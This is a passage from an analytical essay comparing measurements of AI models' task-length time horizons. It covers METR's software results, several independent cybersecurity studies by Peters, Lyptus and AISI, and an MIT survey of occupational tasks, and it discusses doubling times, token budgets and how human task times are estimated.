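An 80% horizon can therefore mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The two are the same at 50%, but at 80% the marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. He argues,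 correctly, that users need to know the marginal horizon.

Moss first wrote that METR computes roughly the typical version, but withdrew the claim after Kwa objected. METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, hard and easy together, so its horizons are closer to the marginal version. Kwa gave horizons for a model he believed was Opus 4.5: 110 minutes using Moss's typical version, 5 minutes using Moss's marginal version and 42 minutes in METR's own analysis. Kwa could not explain why the marginal figure was so low.

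Varying difficulty alone can't explain a horizon as low as 0.8 minutes. With Moss's 4.7-fold spread in difficulty, a model that solved every task no harder than a typical 60-minute one, and failed all the others, would solve 80% of randomly chosen 16-minute tasks. With a less sharp limit and a typical horizon of 21 minutes, the 16 minutes falls to about 11. Something else in the fit must contribute to the rest of the drop, perhaps the way Moss lets some tasks separate strong models from weak ones much less clearly than others.

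Alexander Barry suggested another cause, which is that many human times are rough estimates and Moss's fit treats the errors in them as real differences in difficulty. Barry ran a Bayesian analysis that kept estimated and measured times separate, and his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. Moss replied that if many of the times are only estimates, that would explain why his own 80% horizons are shorter than METR's. So the tenfold error is not established. Two careful Bayesian analyses of nearly the same data disagree with METR in opposite directions, so forecasters should treat any 80% horizon as rough.

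Who is right makes little difference to the growth rate, because Moss's marginal horizons are shorter by about the same factor throughout. They do delay the forecast dates. His date for a one-month horizon at 80% success moves from February 2029 to October 2030 with the linear curve, and is delayed by 11 months with the quadratic one.

### Predicting Claude Opus 4.6

Each doubling time also implies a horizon for later models, which METR's measurements can then contradict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. If T is the doubling time in days, the predicted horizon is

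60 × 2^(346/T) minutes

The original study's doubling time of 207 days gives a predicted horizon of about 190 minutes. A doubling time of 131 days gives about 375 minutes, and 89 days gives about 900. METR's estimate after the March correction was 719 minutes, which corresponds to a doubling time of 97 days.

The original trend's prediction for Opus 4.6 was too low, below even the bottom of METR's interval of 318 minutes to 66 hours. The other two predictions are inside the interval, so this comparison doesn't show which of them is more accurate.

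The result also depends on the starting model:

| Starting model | Days to Opus 4.6 | T = 207 | T = 131 | T = 89 | T that gives 719 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 min) | 346 | 190 | 375 | 900 | 97 days |
| o3 (121 min) | 295 | 325 | 575 | 1,200 | 115 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (320 min) | 73 | 410 | 470 | 565 | 63 days |

Starting from o3, 131 days comes closest, and even the original trend falls just inside the interval. Starting from Opus 4.5, all three predictions are too low, and they are so close together that the test barely distinguishes them. This is still the fairest test of the 131-day and 89-day figures, because METR used models up to Opus 4.5 to calculate them. The data behind those two figures already covered most of the 346 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which means much of their success comes from fitting past data. The 207-day figure comes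 from data that end with o3, in April 2025, so for that figure the comparison is much closer to a real forecast.

The horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes, the doubling time is 151 days if the lower value is right and 101 days if the higher one is. Several of Barry's refits in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put Opus 4.6 at about 7 to 8 hours, which implies a doubling every 113 to 122 days, keeping Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes.

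The comparison also mixes a corrected figure, 719 minutes, with an uncorrected one, the 60 minutes from the January table. If the correction lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by 20%, the largest reduction for any recent model, the implied doubling time would fall from 97 days to 89.

### Other dated checks

The increase in horizon from o3 to GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025, fits the original 207-day doubling time on the TH1 tasks but fits a 131-day doubling time better on the TH1.1 tasks. On TH1, o3 has a horizon of 94 minutes. At 207 days per doubling, that becomes 137 minutes by GPT-5's release, 113 days after o3's, and METR measured 138. On TH1.1, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes, so the same calculation predicts 177 minutes for GPT-5 with a 207-day doubling time and 220 with a 131-day one. The measured horizon is 214 minutes. METR's original interval for GPT-5, 68 to 281 minutes,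 contains all of these horizons.

METR's January update describes growth during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. In a note from the same month, Kwa says horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original study, whereas the seven-month doubling trend predicts 2.4-fold growth over that period. The two accounts are compatible only because the intervals are so wide. Kwa's figure, equivalent to a doubling about every 106 days, describes the estimates better.

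*The Customer Is the Builder* ran a backtest with more models. It fitted a trend to the frontier models released in 2023 and 2024, then compared that trend with the eight later frontier models that METR could measure. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, by a median factor of 3.6, or nearly two doublings.

That is stronger evidence than any single pair of models, but the eight confirmations aren't independent. They all share METR's tasks and human times, and the earlier trend includes the slow period around GPT-4. The authors also chose only frontier models, which by definition did well for their release date, and they warn that this selection and changes in the task mix may have affected the result. A median ratio can't show whether growth was faster throughout or jumped once in early 2025 and then continued at the old rate.

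*I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains in more detail why the forecaster who had relied on the long-run trend guessed too low. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated at over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once and four reliably. The forecaster no longer found it plausible that the best models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. This revision came mainly from the higher starting level and doesn't require a faster trend. Even with a doubling every 196 days, a horizon starting at Opus 4.6's 12 hours would reach about 38 hours by then.

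Later models have also contradicted forecasts of a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a simple sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to 15 of METR's frontier models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They found that growth had already passed its fastest point, on 6 June 2025, when the best models had horizons of roughly 105 minutes. A sigmoid grows fastest at half its final height, so the fit implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Opus 4.5, which came out days after the last model in their data, exceeded that ceiling with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, and the interval for Opus 4.6 begins at 5.3 hours.

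The excellent fit of Ge and colleagues' curve to the older data had been misleading. They minimised squared errors in minutes, so the early models had almost no effect on the fit, whereas METR minimises errors in log time. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the scores aren't comparable. They also tried a more flexible exponential that includes METR's curve as a special case, but its squared error was more than eight times that of METR's curve. Adding flexibility can't make the best possible fit worse, so these scores partly reflect how each curve was fitted.

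Their main proposal multiplies two sigmoids, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. In this model, basic ability grew fastest in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to grow fastest in June 2026. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

At the long-run rate, horizons would have grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to a little over six hours by July 2026. Reasoning would then be about halfway to its limit and basic ability close to its limit, so the combined curve should level off at around 13 hours. Opus 4.6 was already near that in February. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is higher, at least 16 hours, but its interval starts at 8.5 hours, so the forecast isn't quite ruled out. Ruling it out would take a horizon whose whole interval is above 13 hours, and METR would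 need longer tasks than those in TH1.1 to measure one.

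## Independent measurements on cybersecurity tasks

Outside groups have measured more time horizons in cybersecurity than in any other field, largely because even a small group without METR's budget can get tasks, a scoring rule and some human times from hacking contests. In a capture-the-flag contest, each challenge hides a short secret string, the flag, which competitors must find and submit. A script can check the flag, and organisers often record how long each team took.

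Cybersecurity is also close to the software tasks METR measures, and HCAST includes some cybersecurity contest challenges. Agreement between these measurements and METR's therefore provides little evidence about work outside computing.

Models could solve only short tasks at first. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) tested eight models on 40 professional-level contest tasks. The longest task that any model solved without hints had taken human teams 11 minutes, while the hardest task in the set had taken a team nearly 25 hours. The 11-minute figure isn't a 50% horizon, because it ignores shorter tasks that the models failed.

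### Peters's trend from five benchmarks

Four months after METR's study, Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks as a hobby project (*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, 2025). Of these tasks, 362 require terminal commands and take a person between a second and a few minutes. The rest are contest challenges, and only 90 of those come from sets that include tasks longer than ten minutes.

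Each model made one attempt at each task. On the contest challenges, Peters counted an attempt as a failure if the model didn't succeed within 15 or 25 tool calls (actions such as running a command), depending on the benchmark. He found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every five months, and that by mid-2025 they could complete six-minute tasks half the time. METR's figure for software tasks was about an hour.

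The five-month figure depends heavily on very old models. Peters fitted his line to seven models, three from 2019 to 2022 and four from June 2024 onwards. He wanted to include GPT-4 and early Claude and Gemini models, but the companies no longer offered them. GPT-2 and the newest model in his line are 67 months apart, or 13.4 doublings at five months each. Counting back from six minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, while the shortest tasks in the study take a person half a second. The early end of the line is therefore an extrapolation to tasks too short to set or time.

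The study has other weak points, most of which Peters lists himself. Many of the tasks and their solutions were probably in the models' training data. Several times he caught models searching the web for published solutions, and he then restricted their network access. The small model o4-mini got a slightly longer horizon than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he puts down to chance, given one attempt per task and few long tasks. (o4-mini also graded the terminal commands, its own included, though he found no obvious grading errors in the logs.)

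### Whose time counts as human time

Peters thinks much of the tenfold gap to METR comes from differences in the human times. For the 40 Cybench tasks, he used the time of the first team to solve the challenge in the original contest. These are elite teams whose members can work in parallel. He estimated the times for the other contest tasks with AI assistance, using the Cybench times as reference points, so those estimates also reflect the speed of elite teams. METR's baseliners were new to each task and, as METR acknowledges, probably slower than experts. If an elite team takes 6 minutes to solve a challenge and METR's baseliners would take 60, the same model has a 6-minute horizon measured against the elite team and a 60-minute horizon measured against the baseliners.

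He also suggests that cybersecurity work itself may be harder for models than programming. Finding a security weakness often takes a long search with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin the attempt, whereas a programmer can usually see an error message and try again.

The nonprofit Palisade Research invited AI agents to compete in Cyber Apocalypse, a March 2025 contest for which 8,129 human teams had registered. The best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished in the top 10%. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) uses the median competitor's time as the human time and estimates a 50% horizon of about an hour. This is ten times Peters's figure, although the models were no newer than his.

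Differences in competitors' speed can't explain the whole difference between the two studies' results. When Petrov and Volkov used only the times of better-placed teams, the horizon changed but stayed within the same order of magnitude. They also timed each person from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag, so in a five-day contest the time could include sleep, meals and work on other challenges. Outside teams had specially built some of the agents in their study, one of them over about 500 hours, while Peters ran a standard agent with a tight limit on its actions. Together, the two studies show only that the horizon in the first half of 2025 was between a few minutes and about an hour, depending on whose times are used and how they are measured.

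### From Peters to Lyptus

In a November 2025 follow-up, Peters announced an extension led by Jack Payne but gave no new horizon or doubling time. The pair planned to test more models, run three to five attempts per task instead of one, and get time estimates from a paid security professional. They also added two benchmarks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real software vulnerabilities. In the first study, every longer task came from a contest, which Peters called a narrow slice of real offensive work.

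Lyptus Research, a nonprofit, published the results in spring 2026, and Payne put the data online for anyone to reanalyse. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the main findings. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. The study used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the human completion times.

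Lyptus used all five of Peters's benchmarks and the same general method, so its study is closer to a repeat measurement with better human times than to a separate check. Yet Peters found a long-run doubling time of five months and Lyptus found one of 9.8 months, even though both series start with GPT-2 and end only eight months apart.

The new human times probably account for much of this. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of Lyptus's study, gives the range of times for each benchmark, which can be set beside Peters's:

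| Benchmark | Human times in Peters | Human times in Lyptus's study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyBashBench (terminal commands) | 1–30 seconds | 5 seconds–5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 4 seconds–4 minutes | 9.5 seconds–18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' contest) | 10 seconds–10 minutes | 4.5–41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university contest) | 2 minutes–6 hours | 35.4 minutes–6.8 hours |
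| Cybench (professional contests) | 2 minutes–25 hours | 37.4 minutes–6.3 hours |

Lyptus's times are much longer than Peters's for the short tasks, but about the same or shorter for the longest ones. The times in the table therefore span only 12.3 doublings with Lyptus's figures, compared with about 16.5 with Peters's. Models that advance from the shortest tasks towards the longest pass through fewer doublings with Lyptus's times, so they appear to progress more slowly. METR's check on SWE-bench Verified had the same problem. Lyptus also used fewer tasks than Peters, so some of the difference in range may come from which tasks it kept.

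The effect is clearest for GPT-2. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives GPT-2's horizon in Lyptus's study as 30 seconds, about a thousand times longer than Peters's line implies. Going from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours in seven years takes 8.6 doublings, or about one every ten months.

Lyptus's 5.7-month figure doesn't depend on GPT-2, so it is the better guide to recent progress. But Clark's list of the models includes none from 2023, leaving a gap between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and Claude 3 Opus in 2024. The data therefore can't show when growth sped up or whether it did so suddenly.

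Lyptus also measured a much longer horizon than Peters, around three hours for February 2026. At a doubling every five months, Peters's six minutes in June 2025 would have grown to about 18 minutes by then. Most of that tenfold difference can't be faster progress, since Lyptus had lengthened many of the human times and replaced the limit of 25 tool calls with a budget of two million tokens. In the conference talk abstract *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, Miller (2026) calls the work with Peters and Payne exploratory and asks whether defensive tasks would show a similar trend.

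### AISI's two estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, independently measured cybersecurity horizons using its own tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026.

AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It gives each model at most 2.5 million tokens per task. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

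AISI calls the drop in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months an acceleration. Some of it may be, but the two estimates may also cover different periods. AISI gives no start date for the November estimate, while the February trend line starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024. A later start date alone cuts METR's doubling time by more than half. Adding three months of new models could also change the estimate this much if the earlier one used few models, and AISI says its earlier estimates used even fewer than the later one.

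To test the February estimate, AISI left out one model at a time and refitted the line. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result doesn't depend heavily on any single model. This test doesn't measure the effect of task choice or of errors in the human times.

Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human attempts at them. The next two models it tested were Claude Mythos Preview, which solved all six on every attempt under the 2.5-million-token cap, and GPT-5.5, which solved five on every attempt under the same cap. Both models were well above the 8-month and 4.7-month trends, but they failed too few long tasks to set a useful upper limit on their horizons. AISI says it can't tell whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

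A smaller complication is that AISI tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during development) and later a newer one, which did better. A trend line needs one date and one ability for each model. If a group tests the latest checkpoint of new models but only the original version of old ones, or plots an improved checkpoint at the first version's date, it will somewhat overestimate the growth rate.

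AISI also measures how many of 32 sequential steps a model completes in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small corporate network. This measure needs no success curve. AISI reports that, with 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts. Nobody can convert these counts into a doubling time because the steps differ in difficulty, but the counts confirm that the improvement isn't limited to short, separate exercises. The network has no active defenders, and AISI plans to add them.

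### What the token budget does to a horizon

A model's horizon depends on how many tokens it may use. In Lyptus's study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens. According to The Decoder, its horizon on the same tasks was 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens. The difference is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured.

Part of that increase may come from retrying failed tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes the test as a new run of only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The model can therefore pass a task it first failed by bad luck, even if it doesn't need the extra tokens, while tasks it first passed by luck are not rerun.

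The success curve gives an idea of how large this effect could be. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on one attempt, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving it in two is

1 − (1 − p)²

If attempts were independent, a model would have a 50% chance of succeeding within two attempts when its chance on each, p, is about 29%. With β = 1, p falls to 29% on tasks 2.4 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. A second attempt at every failed task, with no extra tokens, could therefore multiply the horizon by up to 2.4, compared with the reported factor of 3.4. With a flatter curve (β = 0.7), second attempts could account for the whole rise. In METR's data, however, a model that fails a task once usually fails it again, so second attempts help much less in practice. Running the failed tasks again at 2 million tokens would separate the effect of a second attempt from that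 of extra tokens.

AISI's tests on simulated networks, like Lyptus's, found that models perform better with larger token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. If that holds more generally, a model's horizon depends on the budget at which it is measured. A 2-million-token result shows what a model can do for a modest sum, so a well-funded attacker could get more from it.

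A larger token budget also shortens the measured doubling time, since recent models gain the most from extra tokens. In Lyptus's study, the 23 months from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.3 Codex contain about four doublings at 5.7 months each. If the larger budget added 1.8 doublings for GPT-5.3 Codex and none for Claude 3 Opus, the doubling time would fall to about four months. Lyptus's researchers also think they are still underestimating the rate of progress. But 5.7 months is still a reasonable estimate of the doubling time when the budget stays the same.

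AISI keeps its cap at 2.5 million tokens partly to make old and new models comparable, and partly because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap lets AISI keep measuring horizons for a little longer, but the results understate what the models can do.

### Which results can be compared

| Study | Tasks | Human times | Budget per attempt | Success threshold | Period | Doubling time |
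| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peters | 552 | mostly AI-assisted estimates, fastest team for Cybench | 15 or 25 tool calls on contest tasks | 50% | 2019–mid-2025 | about 5 months |
| Petrov and Volkov | 62 | median competitor | chosen by each team | 50% | March 2025 | none |
| Lyptus, long run | 291 | calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 50% | 2019–early 2026 | 9.8 months |
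| Lyptus, recent | 291 | calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 50% | 2024–early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | AISI's own suite | timings and expert estimates | not given | 50% and 80% | not given | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | AISI's own suite, six of 8 hours or more | over a third timed, the rest expert estimates | 2.5 million tokens | 80% | late 2024–early 2026 | 4.7 months |

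The fairest comparison is between Lyptus's recent doubling time of 5.7 months and AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months. The two groups used similar budgets and covered similar periods, but they used different experts, and AISI built its own task suite. Their success thresholds also differed, which probably matters little, since AISI's November estimate was the same at 50% and 80%.

These results are harder to compare with METR's. METR's trend line from 2024 has a doubling time of 89 days (2.9 months), about half of Lyptus's. The token budget could explain some of the difference, because METR checks that each model has enough tokens instead of imposing one tight cap. AISI's fit to METR's 80% horizons since late 2024 gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, much closer to AISI's cybersecurity result. Recent horizons in both fields have doubled in roughly three to six months, and the cybersecurity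 results tend toward the slower half of that range.

The long-run doubling times for cybersecurity and software agree less well than they first seemed to. Peters's estimate of five months for cybersecurity looked close to METR's seven for software, and Peters said that the two slopes almost matched. With professionals' times for many of the same tasks, the cybersecurity estimate rose to 9.8 months. METR's long-run trend may still be right for software, but the cybersecurity results no longer offer much support for it.

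The horizon lengths themselves differ far more. In the first half of 2025, one outside study measured a horizon of six minutes and another measured an hour. For Opus 4.6, Lyptus measured 3.2 hours and METR measured 12, a difference of nearly two doublings. But GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6, reached 10.5 hours with the larger budget, so it isn't clear that models are much worse at cybersecurity than at other software work.

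Levels are also comparable only at the same success threshold. AISI's 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 is an 80% horizon, while METR's figure of about two hours on its original suite is a 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so its 80% horizon for Sonnet 4.5 would be roughly 20 to 30 minutes.

Some studies avoid most of these problems by comparing models with each other. In Lyptus's study, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), GLM-5, trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months. AISI made a similar comparison on 70 tasks in July 2026 with a newer version, GLM-5.2, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a lag of four to five months. According to AISI, GLM-5.2 got as far on the simulated corporate network as Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months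 older. These lags would stay the same even if every human time were too long by a factor of three. But they don't measure how fast the frontier is moving, because a steady five-month lag is compatible with any doubling time.

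## Measurements on other kinds of work

In July 2025 METR extended its measurements beyond software and cybersecurity. It fitted its success curve to nine existing benchmarks rather than timing people on new tasks. These benchmarks had public scores for many models and some indication of how long the problems take people.

### Nine benchmarks

By March 2025 the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, competition maths and competitive programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of that group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling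 about every 20 months. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

Forecasters can treat a shorter horizon that grows at the same rate as a delay. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was almost two years behind. At the original study's doubling time of 207 days, it would be more than three years behind.

The gap in level is too large for errors in the human times to explain. The paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which can make a model fail at tasks people find trivial. In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa gives the physical example of making coffee in the real world, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon there at about two minutes.

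The growth rates are less reliable, partly because of how the human times were estimated. For questions in the style of the AIME, an American contest with 15 maths problems in three hours, Kwa set the times himself, having sat the exam four times. He assumed that the longest problem takes five times as long as the shortest, then adjusted for a strong contestant's chance of solving each problem, which he put at 98% for the first and 10% for the last. If he divided the times by those chances, as METR did for OSWorld, the longest time became about 50 times the shortest, so a model advancing from the first problem to the last passes through 5.6 doublings instead of 2.3. METR's main study doesn't adjust for failed human attempts, so the doubling times of three months for the AIME and four months for software are based on human times calculated differently.

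METR also had to guess the slope of some curves, because many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For these, it used the average slope from its software tasks. METR could test this method on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. The actual slope there was much steeper than the software average, and using the average made the estimated horizons grow too fast. For the computer-use benchmarks, METR had only the software average. There is strong evidence that horizons on these benchmarks are short, but the claim that they grow as fast as software horizons is partly an assumption.

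### When longer tasks aren't harder

A horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for models. We can measure this with s, the drop in the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), each time the time a task takes humans doubles. On METR's own tasks, s averages about 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by 1.8. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if s is below 0.25 (a doubling divides the odds by less than 1.28) for more than half the models.

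Questions about videos did not pass because models' success on them was too weakly related to video length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores, METR found that the model's success rate would fall to 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. That number doesn't measure skill, because a person with an interactive player doesn't need to watch the whole video either.

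To test whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and success rate, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, whose makers had marked the segments needed for each answer. Doubling the length of those segments lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, because the questions stay about equally complicated.

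Price is another possible substitute for human time. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark (2025) consists of freelance programming jobs with the price of each. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to price, even though one would expect a job worth ten times as much to take longer and be harder. Kwa still doesn't know why. Perhaps prices depend on how urgently a client needs the work as well as on the hours involved. Without a relation between price and success, a horizon in dollars would be meaningless for these jobs, even though they look much like the software tasks on which METR's method works.

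### A survey of 6,000 work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, is the broadest study of other kinds of work. The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to write realistic examples of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. Then 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in at most 700 words.

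Workers recruited online, with at least six months' experience in the occupation, each rated five answers on a scale from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task would take a person, nearly always after seeing the answers. Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as success, which means that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Their analysis covers 6,648 tasks and over 60,000 ratings.

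Models succeeded 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", in which models improve at tasks of every length together. They read METR's results as closer to a contrasting pattern, "crashing waves", in which models go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length.

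Progress was still fast by METR's measure. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of tasks that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. METR's doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, or 2.9 months, so this looks like a close replication on thousands of new tasks.

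### How a flat curve shortens the doubling time

It isn't one, and the reason is in the arithmetic. Suppose newer models gain g in log-odds per year on tasks of every length:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + g × (release date in years) − s × log₂ t

To keep p the same as models improve, log₂ t has to rise by g/s per year. Each rise of 1 in log₂ t is a doubling of human time, so

doubling time = s/g years

A doubling time can therefore be short because models are improving fast (g is large) or because length makes little difference (s is small).

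In the survey, the rise from 60% to 70% over about 15 months increases the log-odds by 0.44, from 0.41 to 0.85. The log-odds fall by 0.27 when a task is ten times longer, which is 0.08 per doubling of task length, because a doubling is 0.3 of a factor of ten on a log scale. The gain of 0.44 therefore equals 5.4 doublings, or one every 2.8 months. (The fit to frontier models alone has g = 0.41 per year and s = 0.093 per doubling, which gives the published 2.7 months.) With METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling, the same improvement would be only 0.7 of a doubling, and the doubling time would be about 20 months.

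METR's horizons happen to have grown by the same amount over the same period. They went from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, which is also 5.4 doublings in 15 months. The success rates implied by the two sets of fitted curves are nothing alike:

| Human time of task | METR's tasks, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Survey tasks, best models, spring 2024 to summer 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
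| 6 minutes | 46% to 96% | 68% to 78% |
| 90 minutes | 8% to 68% | 60% to 71% |
| 24 hours | 1% to 16% | 51% to 63% |

On METR's 90-minute programming tasks, AI went from almost useless to correct two-thirds of the time, while its answers got somewhat better across the survey's office tasks. Measured in log-odds, the models METR tested improved about six times as much as those in the survey.

The levels are even further apart. With human time in minutes, the unit that reproduces the average success rate of 60%, the survey's pooled curve is

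log(p/(1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ t

The average curve for all 41 models, including weak ones from 2023, reaches 50% at about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. The curve for frontier models reaches 50% at roughly 1,300 hours in August 2025, when METR measured less than four hours for GPT-5. Yet according to Mertens and colleagues, the frontier models' 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes.

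The same curve reaches 167 hours, METR's milestone of a working month, around December 2024. This doesn't establish that AI could do a month's work by then. The date is an extrapolation, since 99% of tasks in the survey take five days or less, and the slope is too flat to support a horizon under METR's rule.

Mertens and colleagues themselves point out that an almost flat curve would give an extremely short doubling time even if it barely moved, and they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. But they write that progress is even faster at higher standards of quality, which is true only of the doubling time. When answers must be better than an average worker's, the doubling time falls from 2.7 months to 1.6, but the time it takes the failure rate to halve rises from 2.2–2.8 years to 3.2–4.5. This is partly because the same gain in log-odds removes a smaller share of failures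 when success is rare.

Their forecast gives success rates rather than doubling times. If the trend continues, models will complete most of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard with a success rate of 88 to 97% by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

### Why is the curve so flat?

Mertens and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the difference in tasks. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, and a long one is often a chain of steps in which one mistake makes the whole task fail, whereas a memo or lesson plan can still be acceptable with a weak paragraph. In Mertens and colleagues' model, the number of steps that must all go right grows with task length, and faster growth makes the curve steeper.

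Mertens and colleagues also tested whether more mundane differences explain why the slope is 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length in the survey but 1.08 in METR's data. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which the survey lacks, but leaving those out only reduces METR's slope to 0.99. (METR's own figure is 0.6 per doubling, or 2.0 per tenfold increase. Mertens and colleagues' figure is probably lower because they pooled models of very different ability, which flattens the curve.) Random error in the workers' time estimates also flattens a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to reduce the slope from 1.08 to 0.27. METR's own estimates suggest a typical error of about a factor of two.

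In the survey, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations is 0.29, close to the 0.27 for all work and still unlike METR's. This suggests that the survey's results differ from METR's because of its format rather than the kind of work. In METR's tests, models write and run code for hours and a script checks whether it works, while in the survey they write one short answer and a worker judges whether a manager would accept it.

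The survey's human times may also include work that the models didn't have to do. A tenth of the tasks supposedly take a person 25 hours or more, yet a 150-word description gives the model everything it needs, and the answer fits in 700 words. A person could spend much of the 25 hours collecting information and talking to colleagues. If so, the tasks with long human times often involve little work for the model, and the curve would be flat regardless of the models' ability.

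A worker who accepts bad answers at random shrinks s and g by about the same proportion, so the doubling time, which depends on their ratio, stays about the same. Errors in the time estimates shrink only s, which makes the doubling time too short. The choice of controls can also shorten it. When Mertens and colleagues compared only tasks within the same occupation, the slope s fell from 0.27 to 0.17. If the frontier slope fell in proportion, the doubling time would drop from 2.7 months to 1.7 without any model having improved faster.

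Despite these problems, the survey can still be a useful guide to how often AI gives acceptable answers. Success rates on the written parts of jobs ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation and repair. In 11 of the 22 occupational groups, task length had no statistically significant effect on success, so a success rate is informative for that kind of work but a time horizon isn't.

### Mathematical puzzles

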